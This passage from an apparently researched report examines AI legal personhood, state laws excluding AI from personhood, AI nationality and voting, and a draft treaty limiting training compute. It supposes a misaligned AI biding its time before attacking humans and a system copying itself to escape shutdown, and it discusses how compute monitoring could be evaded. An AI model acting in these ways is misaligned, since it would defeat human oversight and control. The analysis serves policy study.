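Rights could also make the danger worse. A moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully for years, spend its earnings on research and weapons, and attack once it no longer needed humans. By then, humans would lose a fight they might have won earlier.

Salib and Goldstein respond that AI rights should come with duties. An AI system could keep its rights only if it did not improve its own abilities without human oversight or buy weapons or political influence. It might also have to report how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of its weights. Penalties would depend on how much closer an offence brought the system to escaping control, even if the offence had not yet harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any general right to privacy, or to copy or improve themselves.

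These rules resemble company law, but a regulator can dissolve a company that disobeys. The duties would hold only while humans could detect and punish violations, so they depend on the human control they are supposed to preserve. Salib and Goldstein reply that a strong misaligned system without rights would attack anyway, and that rights would at worst delay the conflict. This reply is persuasive only if their first game is accurate and conflict is the default.

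*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give an AI system inalienable ownership of its weights and the computers it needs to exist. Regulators would then find it much harder to demand copies or shut the system down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights and emergency shutdown are compatible, because human rights law already balances one person's rights against other people's and requires fair procedures. For example, operators might pause a dangerous system at once and hold a hearing before deleting it. A system that had already copied itself elsewhere could escape both the pause and the deletion.

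Salib and Goldstein write that a ban on creating such systems until developers can make them safe "might be wise, if feasible". They propose rights because they see political, geostrategic and practical barriers to a ban.

### The moral argument, and the dispute about consciousness

The moral argument for rights starts from what may be good or bad for the AI system itself. If a system can suffer, people can wrong it, and a law that lets its owner do anything to it allows serious wrongs. This argument supports protecting the system even if it could never threaten anyone.

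Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status. Some think consciousness, or having experiences, is enough. Others also require the ability to feel pleasure or pain, and still others base moral status on having goals that can be fulfilled or frustrated. An AI agent could meet the last standard without the others, and its behaviour would provide better evidence of goals than of feelings. Goldstein and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2025 that some existing AI systems may already have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them.

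There is also no settled scientific theory of consciousness. One group of theories explains consciousness by the way information moves through a mind, which a computer might imitate. Others attribute it to quantum effects in living brains or to a body's relationship to its surroundings, and a chatbot has neither. Some theorists think that consciousness is an illusion even in humans.

Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, whom Alexander and Caviola cite, try to reach a conclusion without settling these disputes. In a 2025 paper, they argue that people should give some moral weight to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will meet this standard by 2030. Similarly, a driver slows down for a shape in the road that is probably a bag, because it could be a child.

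Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting personhood to frontier AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They think the way current neural networks are built makes them unlikely to be conscious, though they don't rule out artificial consciousness. They also argue that even a conscious frontier system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that this problem is growing as such systems come to resemble swarms.

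The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Something unlikely can still have a non-negligible chance of being true, so Sebo and Long's argument could hold even if most of Hoel and Aguirre's doubts about consciousness are justified. The point about swarms does more to weaken the case for personhood, because a court must be able to identify who or what holds a right. But it wouldn't justify tormenting the system. The law could protect some AI systems from cruelty without making them persons, as it already protects dogs. Alexander and Caviola list welfare laws for AI as an option separate from personhood.

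Salib and Goldstein would rather not base AI rights on moral status. They worry that officials would choose the wrong theory, or apply the right one badly, and so deny protection to systems that suffer. They also doubt that voters would accept the sacrifices involved, since most countries allow factory farming even though few people doubt that pigs can suffer. They think rights to trade and own property would benefit AI systems anyway, by letting each pursue whatever is good for it. That might work for a capable agent, though a simpler system that could suffer but not negotiate would gain very little.

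### The four exclusion laws

Idaho passed the first exclusion law in 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The governor signed House Bill 720 on 31 March, and it took effect on 1 July, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2022). Under the section it added to the Idaho Code, *Personhood Status* (2023), "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". A second sentence preserves the status of companies, cities and other bodies that Idaho law already recognised.

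AI was a minor part of that debate, which Alexander and Caviola say was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group, described the bill as protecting people's right to own animals, natural resources and technology. Idaho would now have to change this law before it could make a river a legal person, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui.

North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The North Dakota legislature changed the state's general definition of "person" to exclude AI, animals and inanimate objects. Utah's law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising the legal personhood of AI, plants, bodies of water and the weather, among other things.

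Tennessee's law, which the law firm Orrick dates to 23 April 2026, deals only with machines. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, it says that a "person" in the state's code does not include AI, "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". The House passed it by 93 votes to 2 and the Senate by 26 to 6. The sponsors' original bill would also have said that machines are not "life" or "natural persons", but the summary of the final law mentions only "person".

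The sponsors explained their reasons in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Representative Michele Reneau mentioned chatbots on election ballots, companies considering AI chief executives, and people who had died by suicide after becoming attached to chatbots. She wanted to protect inalienable rights that belong to humans. Senator Mark Pody wanted a line between man-made systems and "God-created life".

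As of early December 2026, no other state is known to have enacted an exclusion law. Alexander and Caviola counted the same four in September, along with bills in 12 states since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but Oklahoma is not among the four. Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that Ohio was unlikely to act before the legislature's December deadline.

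### Bills that declare AI non-sentient

Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go beyond legal status by declaring that AI systems are not sentient and listing things they may not do. The Missouri bill would bar AI from owning property, being a spouse or managing a company, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). It would also make the owner or user responsible for any harm. Its sponsor, Senator Mike Moon, had tried an AI companion and noticed that it never told him he was wrong. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that unclear definitions would lead to lawsuits and discourage investment.

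Ohio's House Bill 469 attracted ridicule for banning marriage to chatbots. Its sponsor, Representative Thaddeus Claggett, said he cared more about keeping AI out of financial and legal decisions, according to WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn* (2026). He has also given a religious reason, that only humans are made in the image of God. He told reporters that a donkey would not become human by learning to speak, and that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient".

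The bans on AI managers matter for the company structures that Bayern and Brensing proposed. Alexander and Caviola point out that the four existing laws do not settle whether software may run a company that is itself a legal person. Missouri's bill would prohibit this, at least for an AI system that formally held the post of manager or director.

Support is not limited to one party. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, is preparing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). She wants to stop people from escaping criminal responsibility by using AI to commit crimes (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

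### Are these laws premature?

Alexander and Caviola think so. The laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems have no rights to remove. Mainly, they stop judges in these states from developing the law towards AI personhood through their decisions. If Salib and Goldstein turned out to be right, a state with an exclusion law would have to repeal it before an AI system could sign a contract in its own name. The Regulatory Review likewise complains that these laws close the question permanently. "Permanently" is too strong, because a later legislature can repeal a statute, though Alexander and Caviola are right that repeal can be difficult.

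They object more strongly to legislators deciding whether AI can be conscious. Legislators can decide how the law treats a machine, but their vote does not affect whether it can feel. This is a good objection to the Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin bills, but it does not apply to Idaho's statute, which does not mention consciousness.

Some sponsors want these laws to keep humans accountable. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would". Public Radio Tulsa reported that he wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI for car crashes or for what a chatbot said to a child. An exclusion law rules out a shell like Courier, the imaginary AI van driver with no money, if Courier is the AI system itself, but it doesn't make anyone else pay. An injured cyclist would still have to show that a human or a company was liable, which Alexander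 and Caviola warn could be difficult when an advanced agent acts independently.

Legislators can deal with that problem directly. A New Jersey bill introduced in October 2026 would class chatbots as consumer products, and their providers could be liable for harm even if they had taken all reasonable care, according to Giella (2026) in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. The legislature would not have to decide whether a chatbot could ever be a person. For accountability alone, such a bill seems more useful than an exclusion law.

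The worry about concentrated power is harder to dismiss. A company could copy an AI system a million times, and if each copy could vote, the company might control an election. An AI agent with property rights could become very rich. Alexander and Caviola agree that both risks are real but prefer narrower laws, such as a ban on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts and the stock market. But a ban on bank accounts would leave little of Salib and Goldstein's proposal, so even these narrower laws could rule out rights that might be useful.

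A different argument against AI personhood is based on human dignity. Pody and Claggett hold that personhood expresses what is special about human beings, and that giving it to a machine would be wrong even if nobody lost money or power. Their religious premise won't persuade everyone. Companies are also already legal persons, and few people think this lowers the status of human beings. The argument is stronger against recognising AI systems as natural persons, a category that now contains only humans.

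Exclusion laws can also be defended without these claims. Creating a new kind of person affects everyone, so it is reasonable to leave that decision to elected legislators instead of a judge hearing a single case. A statute limited to that point could avoid the subject of consciousness and include a review date, which Idaho's law lacks.

### UNESCO and Harari

The only intergovernmental statement of this kind is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021. Paragraph 68, on liability, advises states that responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons and that AI systems should not have legal personality. The Recommendation does not bind states. Because the paragraph is about responsibility for harm, it also leaves them free to protect an AI system's welfare without making it a legal person.

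The historian Yuval Noah Harari went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, calling for a global ban on AI legal personhood. The newsletter post *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, from Future of Citizenship, partly agrees with him. Unlike an AI system, a company is a group of humans whom the law treats as one person so that they can share risk.

The post criticizes Harari for not saying what should happen instead. Under the medieval rule of deodand, a bale of hay that fell on someone could be guilty. Modern courts blame the owner of the hay or the barn. Unlike hay, an AI system makes its own decisions, and a ban on personhood doesn't tell a court whom to blame. This is a fair criticism of a ban on its own, but lawmakers could combine one with strict liability for owners or developers.

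### The Pro-Human AI Declaration's double demand

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) combines a ban on personhood with rules on liability and on what developers may build. Civil society groups wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, as Hardin (2026) describes in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. The Future of Life Institute, an American research and campaign group, announced it on 4 March 2026. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the institute, co-wrote *The Rights Monster*. The declaration's unusually mixed supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the former Obama adviser Susan Rice, religious leaders and trade unions. As a private statement, it has no legal force.

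One of its 33 principles, headed "No AI Personhood", contains two requirements. The first is that AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood". This rule is for legislatures and courts, and a law excluding AI systems from personhood would satisfy it. A separate principle bars companies from using AI as a liability shield, so the ban on personhood has a purpose beyond making sure that someone pays for accidents.

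The second demand, that "AI systems should not be designed such that they deserve personhood", is addressed to developers and applies before a system exists. Without it, the Declaration would have an obvious moral problem. If a laboratory built an AI system that could suffer and make moral choices, and that deserved the same protection as a human being, a state that followed the first demand would have to refuse it that protection. The second demand is meant to prevent this by keeping developers from building such a system, as Bryson also recommends.

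The second demand therefore limits which AI systems may be created, although it appears under a heading about legal status. It differs from the Declaration's separate call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The second demand would allow a superintelligent system that felt nothing and deserved no rights, but might rule out a much less capable system that could suffer, even if that system posed no danger to anyone.

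To obey the second demand, a developer would need to know which features make a system deserve to be a person. If the ability to feel is one of them, the developer would have to avoid designs that might produce feelings, and theories of consciousness disagree about which designs those are. Training a chatbot to deny that it has feelings would not be enough, since its output about them is poor evidence either way. Regulators would face the same uncertainty as the registrar who had to decide which systems should receive an existence certificate, but they would face it before the system was built. They could ban every design that any leading theory associates with consciousness. That would be safer for any AI system that might suffer, but it could also prohibit many systems that feel nothing.

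## What citizenship would add

Suppose a developer still built an AI system that deserved personhood, and a country recognised it as a natural person. The system would have basic rights but not citizenship. In Alexander and colleagues' ordering, legal identity comes first, when officials register that the person exists. Nationality comes next, either automatically at birth or through a statutory procedure. Political rights, such as voting and holding office, come last, under that country's law.

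For a human baby, the first two steps often happen together. A birth certificate from Chicago shows both that a girl exists and that she is American. Officials in Tokyo would also register a girl born there to Canadian parents, but she would not be Japanese. An AI system has no parents, and its birthplace could be the data centre where its developer trained it, the company's headquarters or the server where an instance started, so lawmakers would have to settle its nationality separately.

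### Which rights depend on nationality

Most basic rights do not depend on citizenship. The main United Nations treaty on these rights is the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors how states apply the treaty, explained in *General Comment 15, The position of aliens under the Covenant* (1986) that its rights generally belong to everyone in a country, including foreigners and stateless people. A government may not torture or enslave a foreigner, and it must respect her privacy and freedom of speech and give her a fair hearing in court. A recognised AI system could claim similar treatment if judges were willing to extend the treaty to it, even though the treaty gives the right to life to "every human being".

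Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives "every citizen", rather than every person, the right to vote, stand for election and have access to public service. Countries can also let non-citizens vote, as New Zealand does for permanent residents who have lived there for a year. A legislature that wanted to recognise AI systems without giving them the vote would therefore have to check whether its election law refers to citizens or to residents.

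Foreigners also have no general right to enter a country or live there. Once a foreigner is there lawfully, the government can expel her only by a lawful decision, which she can normally challenge. Citizens are more secure because under Article 12 of the Covenant a state may not arbitrarily stop anyone from entering "his own country".

For an AI system, entering a country might mean having its weights copied to a server there. A government could refuse entry to a foreign system. But if the system were a citizen that other countries had expelled as dangerous, its own country might have to take it back or argue that refusing was not arbitrary.

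Citizenship also brings protection abroad. If a foreign state breaks international law in its treatment of someone, that person's state can take up the claim, which lawyers call diplomatic protection. Suppose Brazil unlawfully seized the servers running an AI system with Canadian citizenship. Canada could demand compensation from Brazil, although international law would not require Canada to.

### An AI system without a nationality

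If one country recognised an AI system as a natural person but no country accepted it as a citizen, it would be stateless. It could still go to court and object to being sold. Jaynes (2019), in *Legal personhood for artificial intelligence*, likewise suggests that a "nationless entity" could arguably have a limited number of civil liberties.

An AI system with rights but no citizenship could not count on a vote, on entry to any country or on a government to protect it abroad. If the country that recognised it decided to expel it, no other country would have to accept it. A 1954 United Nations convention entitles stateless people to identity papers and, if they live lawfully in a country that has joined, to travel documents. The travel documents help only if another country agrees to let the holder in.

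Stateless people often have trouble using even the rights they hold. *Article 15*, an account of the right to nationality, describes a former Cambodian refugee who lived in Viet Nam for 35 years. He could not own property, send his children to school or buy a motorbike. Cambodia had renounced him, but Viet Nam required him to give up Cambodian citizenship before it would naturalise him. In 2010 Viet Nam granted citizenship to about 6,000 people in this position.

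An AI system could be worse off than a stateless human, because every country accepts that the human is a person. If one country recognised an AI system as a person, another that treated AI systems as objects might still class it as imported goods, and its courts might ask who owned it. Citizenship might not solve this problem, since a country that rejects AI personhood could also reject AI citizenship.

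### Who decides, and who must accept the decision

International law leaves nationality mostly to each state. Under Article 1 of the 1930 Hague *Convention on Certain Questions Relating to the Conflict of Nationality Law*, each state determines by its own law who its nationals are. Other states must recognise that law if it is consistent with treaties, international custom and generally accepted principles of nationality.

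The convention does not expressly limit nationality to human beings, but its articles on wives, adopted children and foundlings show that its drafters had humans in mind. A child whose parents are both unknown has the nationality of the country of birth. If a court applied this rule to an AI system, the developer could choose the system's nationality by choosing the location of the data centre.

Article 15 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) provides that "everyone has the right to a nationality" and that no one may lose it arbitrarily, but it doesn't specify which state must grant it. *Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Articles 13-15*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example that Ireland does not have to naturalise someone from Senegal because he asks. The binding International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) is narrower and gives only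 children a right to acquire a nationality. Even if a court read "everyone" to include AI systems, Article 15 would not determine which country had to accept one as a national.

A state can make almost anyone its citizen, but other states do not always have to recognize that citizenship. The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Nottebohm Case (Liechtenstein v. Guatemala)* (1955). Friedrich Nottebohm was a German businessman who had lived in Guatemala since 1905. In October 1939, a month after the Second World War began, he applied for citizenship of neutral Liechtenstein while visiting his brother there. Liechtenstein waived its legal requirement of three years' residence. He agreed to pay 37,500 Swiss francs in fees plus a yearly tax, and he took the oath of allegiance eleven days after applying.

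Nottebohm went back to Guatemala, which treated him as an enemy national during the war. He was deported in 1943, and Guatemala took his property and later refused to readmit him. Liechtenstein sued on his behalf and lost by eleven votes to three. The judges held that Guatemala did not have to accept his citizenship as a basis for diplomatic protection, because it did not reflect a "genuine connection" between him and Liechtenstein. They judged the connection by where he lived and did business, where his family was and what he intended to do. They did not question his citizenship inside Liechtenstein. If he had lost his German nationality, as Liechtenstein maintained, the ruling left him with no state that could bring his claim.

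The judgment concerned only Guatemala and only the right to bring this claim. Spiro (2019), in *Nottebohm and 'Genuine Link'*, argues that a genuine link was never a general requirement of international law and that later courts have given it little support. On his view, states have wide discretion over nationality, and a government cannot refuse to recognise a foreign citizen merely because her ties to her country are weak.

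Even so, Guatemala's argument would be easy to make against an AI system. If a small state sold citizenship to a model whose developer was in California and whose instances ran in twelve countries, the model would have no family or home in that state, and its "residence" might be one rented server. A robot that had worked in one town for ten years would have a much better case.

Incorporation would avoid most of this difficulty. A company already has a nationality for diplomatic protection, normally that of the country where it is incorporated, though this nationality does not include a vote. If a government seized the property of a company set up for an AI system, the company's home state could object without calling the system a citizen.

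### Sophia and Shibuya Mirai

In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a robot named Sophia. It could have made the robot a citizen under its own law, but there is little sign that it did, since no statute, royal order or naturalisation decision behind the announcement is known. Saudi Arabia also had not first recognised Sophia as a person.

Critics quickly compared Sophia with people in Saudi Arabia. Sophia had appeared on stage without a male guardian, while Saudi women still needed a guardian's permission to travel abroad. Many migrant workers had lived in the country for years with little hope of citizenship. Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company that made the robot, kept it and continued to exhibit it around the world. Saudi Arabia holds no national elections, so the announcement could not have tested whether a robot may vote in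 one.

The Tokyo case, a few weeks later, was more modest. Shibuya, one of the city's wards, gave a special certificate of residence to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy. People could message it on the Line app, which the ward hoped would make local government more approachable. The certificate did not make the chatbot a Japanese national. It would not have given even a human the right to vote, because foreign residents of Japan cannot vote in public elections.

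Japanese local governments had given out honorary certificates before. In 2003 a ward in Yokohama issued one to Tama-chan, a seal that had swum up a local river. Foreign residents protested because the ordinary register of residents excluded them at the time.

Chesterman compares Sophia's citizenship with a 2014 announcement that a Hong Kong investment firm had appointed a computer program called Vital to its board of directors. The appointment had no legal effect under Hong Kong law, and the managing partner later conceded that the firm had merely treated Vital as a board member with observer status. Jaynes takes Sophia more seriously, and assumes for the sake of argument that countries around the world will grant citizenship to future systems like it. The two cases of 2017 are poor evidence for that assumption, because neither government is known to have given the machine a right it could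 use.

### Eleven million new voters

Real citizenship for AI systems would let a company create voters by copying its model. Suppose a country has 10 million human voters and its law makes every instance a citizen with one vote. If a company started 11 million instances, they would have 52% of the votes and could win an election even if every human voted against them. If only 7 million humans voted, slightly more than 7 million instances would be enough.

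A human population growing at 1% a year would take about 75 years to go from 10 million to 21 million, and its new members would grow up with different parents and opinions. The company might need only a few days for the same increase. Instances with the same weights and similar information would probably choose the same candidate, even with a secret ballot, so the company would not have to order them to vote a certain way, which the law would presumably forbid.

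The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a wider problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a 2021 essay that Alexander and colleagues cite. Someone could mass-produce digital minds, and each might live well on very few resources, so together they could have stronger claims to resources and influence than humanity has. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring these minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, but that naively respecting those interests could be disastrous for humans.

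### What each remedy would give up

The country could give one vote to each model instead of each instance. The 11 million copies would then have one of 10,000,001 votes. But a little extra training changes a model's weights, so the company could make 11 million slightly different models and ask for a vote for each. Lawmakers would have to decide how different two models must be to get separate votes, and there is no agreed way to do that.

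This rule would also be unfair to instances that had developed differently. If one had spent ten years nursing patients in a village and another had spent ten years running a port, each with its own memories, they might want different things from the government but would still have to agree on one ballot.

Parliament could instead have AI systems share a fixed total of 1 million votes, however many instances existed. Each of the 11 million instances would have one eleventh of a vote, and together they would have about 9% of all votes. Starting more instances would not increase that share, but a united AI bloc could still decide a close election. If human voters split 5.2 million to 4.8 million, the bloc could make the losing side win by 5.8 million to 5.2 million. A company could also make enough copies of its system to outvote independent AI systems within the AI share.

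Making AI citizens share a vote would abandon the principle that citizens' votes count equally. Both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights require "universal and equal suffrage". A government that made AI systems citizens but gave their votes less weight would have to explain why the principle did not apply to them.

A waiting period would leave votes equal but make them expensive. Suppose the country copied Liechtenstein's three-year rule and running one instance cost a dollar a day. The company would have to spend about $12 billion before its 11 million instances could vote. At ten cents a day it would spend $1.2 billion, which is not much for lasting control of a government. The rule would also have to require the instances to run throughout, because storing weights on a disk for three years costs almost nothing. A system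 with a real connection to the country would have to wait as long as one a company created to win an election. Governments also sometimes waive such rules for applicants who can pay, as Liechtenstein did for Nottebohm.

A yearly limit on new AI citizens would be more effective. If the country admitted 10,000 a year, it would need 1,100 years to admit all 11 million. After 50 years there would be 500,000 AI voters, or less than 5% of the electorate if the human population stayed the same. But officials would have to choose among the applicants, and whoever controlled the selection could favour systems with convenient opinions.

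The simplest remedy is to give AI systems no vote, and it is the only one that doesn't require deciding what counts as one AI system. Alexander and Caviola, who prefer such a ban to a full exclusion law, note a possible drawback, which is that taking part in elections might encourage AI agents to adopt human norms of civic duty, though this is speculative so far. A more obvious drawback is that AI systems would have to obey laws they had no say in, and politicians would have little reason to listen to them. A ban also wouldn't prevent a rich or persuasive AI system from influencing voters.

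### Civil rights without political rights

Foreign residents and children have civil rights without full political rights. An AI system could likewise have the right to a fair hearing, or to own property, without citizenship or the vote. Alexander and Caviola distinguish among welfare protection, political rights, and a limited legal status that imposes duties or liability. A legislature could grant any one of these without the others.

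Withholding citizenship from AI systems would be legally easier than making them citizens who could not vote. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows states to reserve voting for citizens, but it protects citizens from "unreasonable restrictions" on that right. A government could argue that restricting AI citizens' right to vote is reasonable because copying a system could multiply its votes, but it would not need this argument if the systems were only residents.

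The comparison with foreigners and children is imperfect. A child will grow up, and a foreigner can usually vote in her own country or apply for citizenship where she lives. An AI system with no nationality and no way to obtain one could never vote. If its interests were as important as a human's, this would be a serious injustice, and Shulman and Bostrom's warning about neglect would apply. The lack of a vote would matter much less for a system that felt nothing and existed only to carry out contracts.

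Each copy of an AI system with civil rights would also have those rights. If each of the 11 million instances were a natural person with a right to continued existence, the company could not simply switch them off for good after losing an election. Running them at a dollar a day each would cost about $4 billion a year, and the state might have to pay if the company went bankrupt. Pausing them would be cheaper, but they would still have a claim to run again. A country that recognised AI systems as natural persons would therefore have a reason to limit how many instances companies could start, even if the instances could not vote.

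## How a ban on building advanced AI would work

A creation ban would apply before there was any AI system to register or give a vote, so its drafters have to describe something nobody has built yet in words an inspector can apply. Bloomington's ordinance shows how hard this is, since its author considers it unenforceable for now.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by proposing limits on the number of operations in a training run. Governments would also keep track of the chips that perform those operations and restrict research that would make the limits obsolete. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call their numbers best guesses. The treaty would have no end date, and they leave the exact conditions for lifting the ban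 open to debate.

### Why the limits count operations

Article I forbids superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not apply that definition to a half-trained model, so the draft adds a presumption that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Officials would have to show only how large the training run was, not what the finished system could do.

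Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers can estimate in advance how many operations the training will take, usually as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training material. The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights.

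| Training run | Estimated operations | Under the draft Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New model, 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^21 | Free to go ahead |
| New model, 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| New model, 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Existing model, 70 billion parameters, 300 billion more tokens | 1.26 × 10^23 | Forbidden |

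The draft forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring above 10^22. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the third row takes more than six times the upper limit, while the 7-billion-parameter model falls between the two thresholds.

The last row follows from a stricter limit of 10^23 operations on post-training, in which developers train a model further after its first, general stage of training, for example to follow instructions or solve problems step by step. The draft treats all further training of models older than the treaty as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each and had published the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people from running those models, but they could forbid large improvements to them.

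Even in 2025, the main limit was lower than the amount of computation leading developers used to train their models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues compare the limit to those in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which restricted the size of warships and made the naval powers scrap dozens of them.

### Getting approval for a medium-sized run

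If a company wanted to train the 7-billion-parameter model, its government would first have to report the plan to the treaty's technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body. The report would include all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the number of operations. The agency's staff could examine the data under supervision but could not take copies.

Inspectors representing the United States and China would then visit the facility to check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Either country's inspectors could refuse permission or demand changes. Once training began, the agency could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

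The agency could also make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and these could go above 10^24. The United States or China could veto an exception.

A company might try to avoid the post-training limit by splitting one large job into several runs of 9 × 10^22. Each would still need approval, so inspectors could refuse the later ones. Runs just under 10^22 would need no approval, so the final treaty would have to define when a series of small runs counts as one.

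### Finding the chips

These limits would achieve little if developers could train in secret, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than software. The draft measures computing power against the H100, a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that the government had declared to the technical agency. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

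Governments would have 120 days to find, register and gather these clusters. After that, they would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction. Owners would keep their chips, though a small company might have to move them to a declared facility and use them remotely. A large data centre could stay where it was if inspectors had access.

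Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips is difficult to hide because of its size and electricity use, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Officials would need sales records, interviews with technicians and help from whistleblowers, to whom the treaty would offer asylum.

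New chips would be easier to track because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China's chip industry is growing, so inspectors would need the same access there.

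The 16-chip limit fits the main training limits fairly well. At half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. The owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore train past 10^22 operations without the required approval in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10^24, where new models are forbidden. The post-training limit of 10^23 is much easier to break, because the same chips would reach it in 73 days.

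### Checking what the chips do

The draft lets people keep running existing models, so many of the chips in declared facilities would still be in use. Inspectors would have to distinguish this work, called inference, from training. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and require operators to declare each job. They could then rerun some of the jobs to check the declarations.

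They could also restrict the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than inference did, so slow cables would allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of its training generating answers. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

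Inference may also be dangerous if the model can do AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much this way. They warned that if developers trained a model that could substantially automate AI research, governments would need more invasive measures to control inference too.

There is now evidence that this has begun. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated AI research at the developer Anthropic in autumn 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarises the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained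 most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, was published.

A government that adopted the draft today would therefore need to know how people were using existing models and whether anyone was training new ones. One customer might use a model to repair a hospital's software while another used the same model to design a better training method. Both tasks would generate code on the same chips, and an inspector might have to read confidential work to tell them apart.

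### Restricting research

Limits on training would gradually fail if researchers kept finding ways to train more capable AI with the same number of operations. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into ways to train AI outside monitored facilities and into designing or manufacturing better AI chips.

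The technical agency would classify each kind of restricted research as controlled or banned. Scientists could continue controlled research under monitoring, but nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research. Someone developing a program to read X-rays could carry on as before, as long as the work did not advance general abilities.

Inspectors would have to monitor researchers as well as chips. The United States and China could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a few of them might be able to work on an entirely new kind of AI using only ordinary computers. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project but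 could miss a small one.

A 1946 American law is a precedent for this kind of secrecy. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produced it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates free speech. A ban on publishing training methods would raise the same question for a field with many more people and peaceful uses.

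The forbidden research would also be hard to define. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a similar definition for a milder rule, which would limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They concluded that the boundaries were too fuzzy for a perfect definition and that it was better to include some harmless work than to miss work that speeds up AI. A research ban drafted on the same principle could stop some useful safety research, since a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

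### How fast the threshold would go out of date

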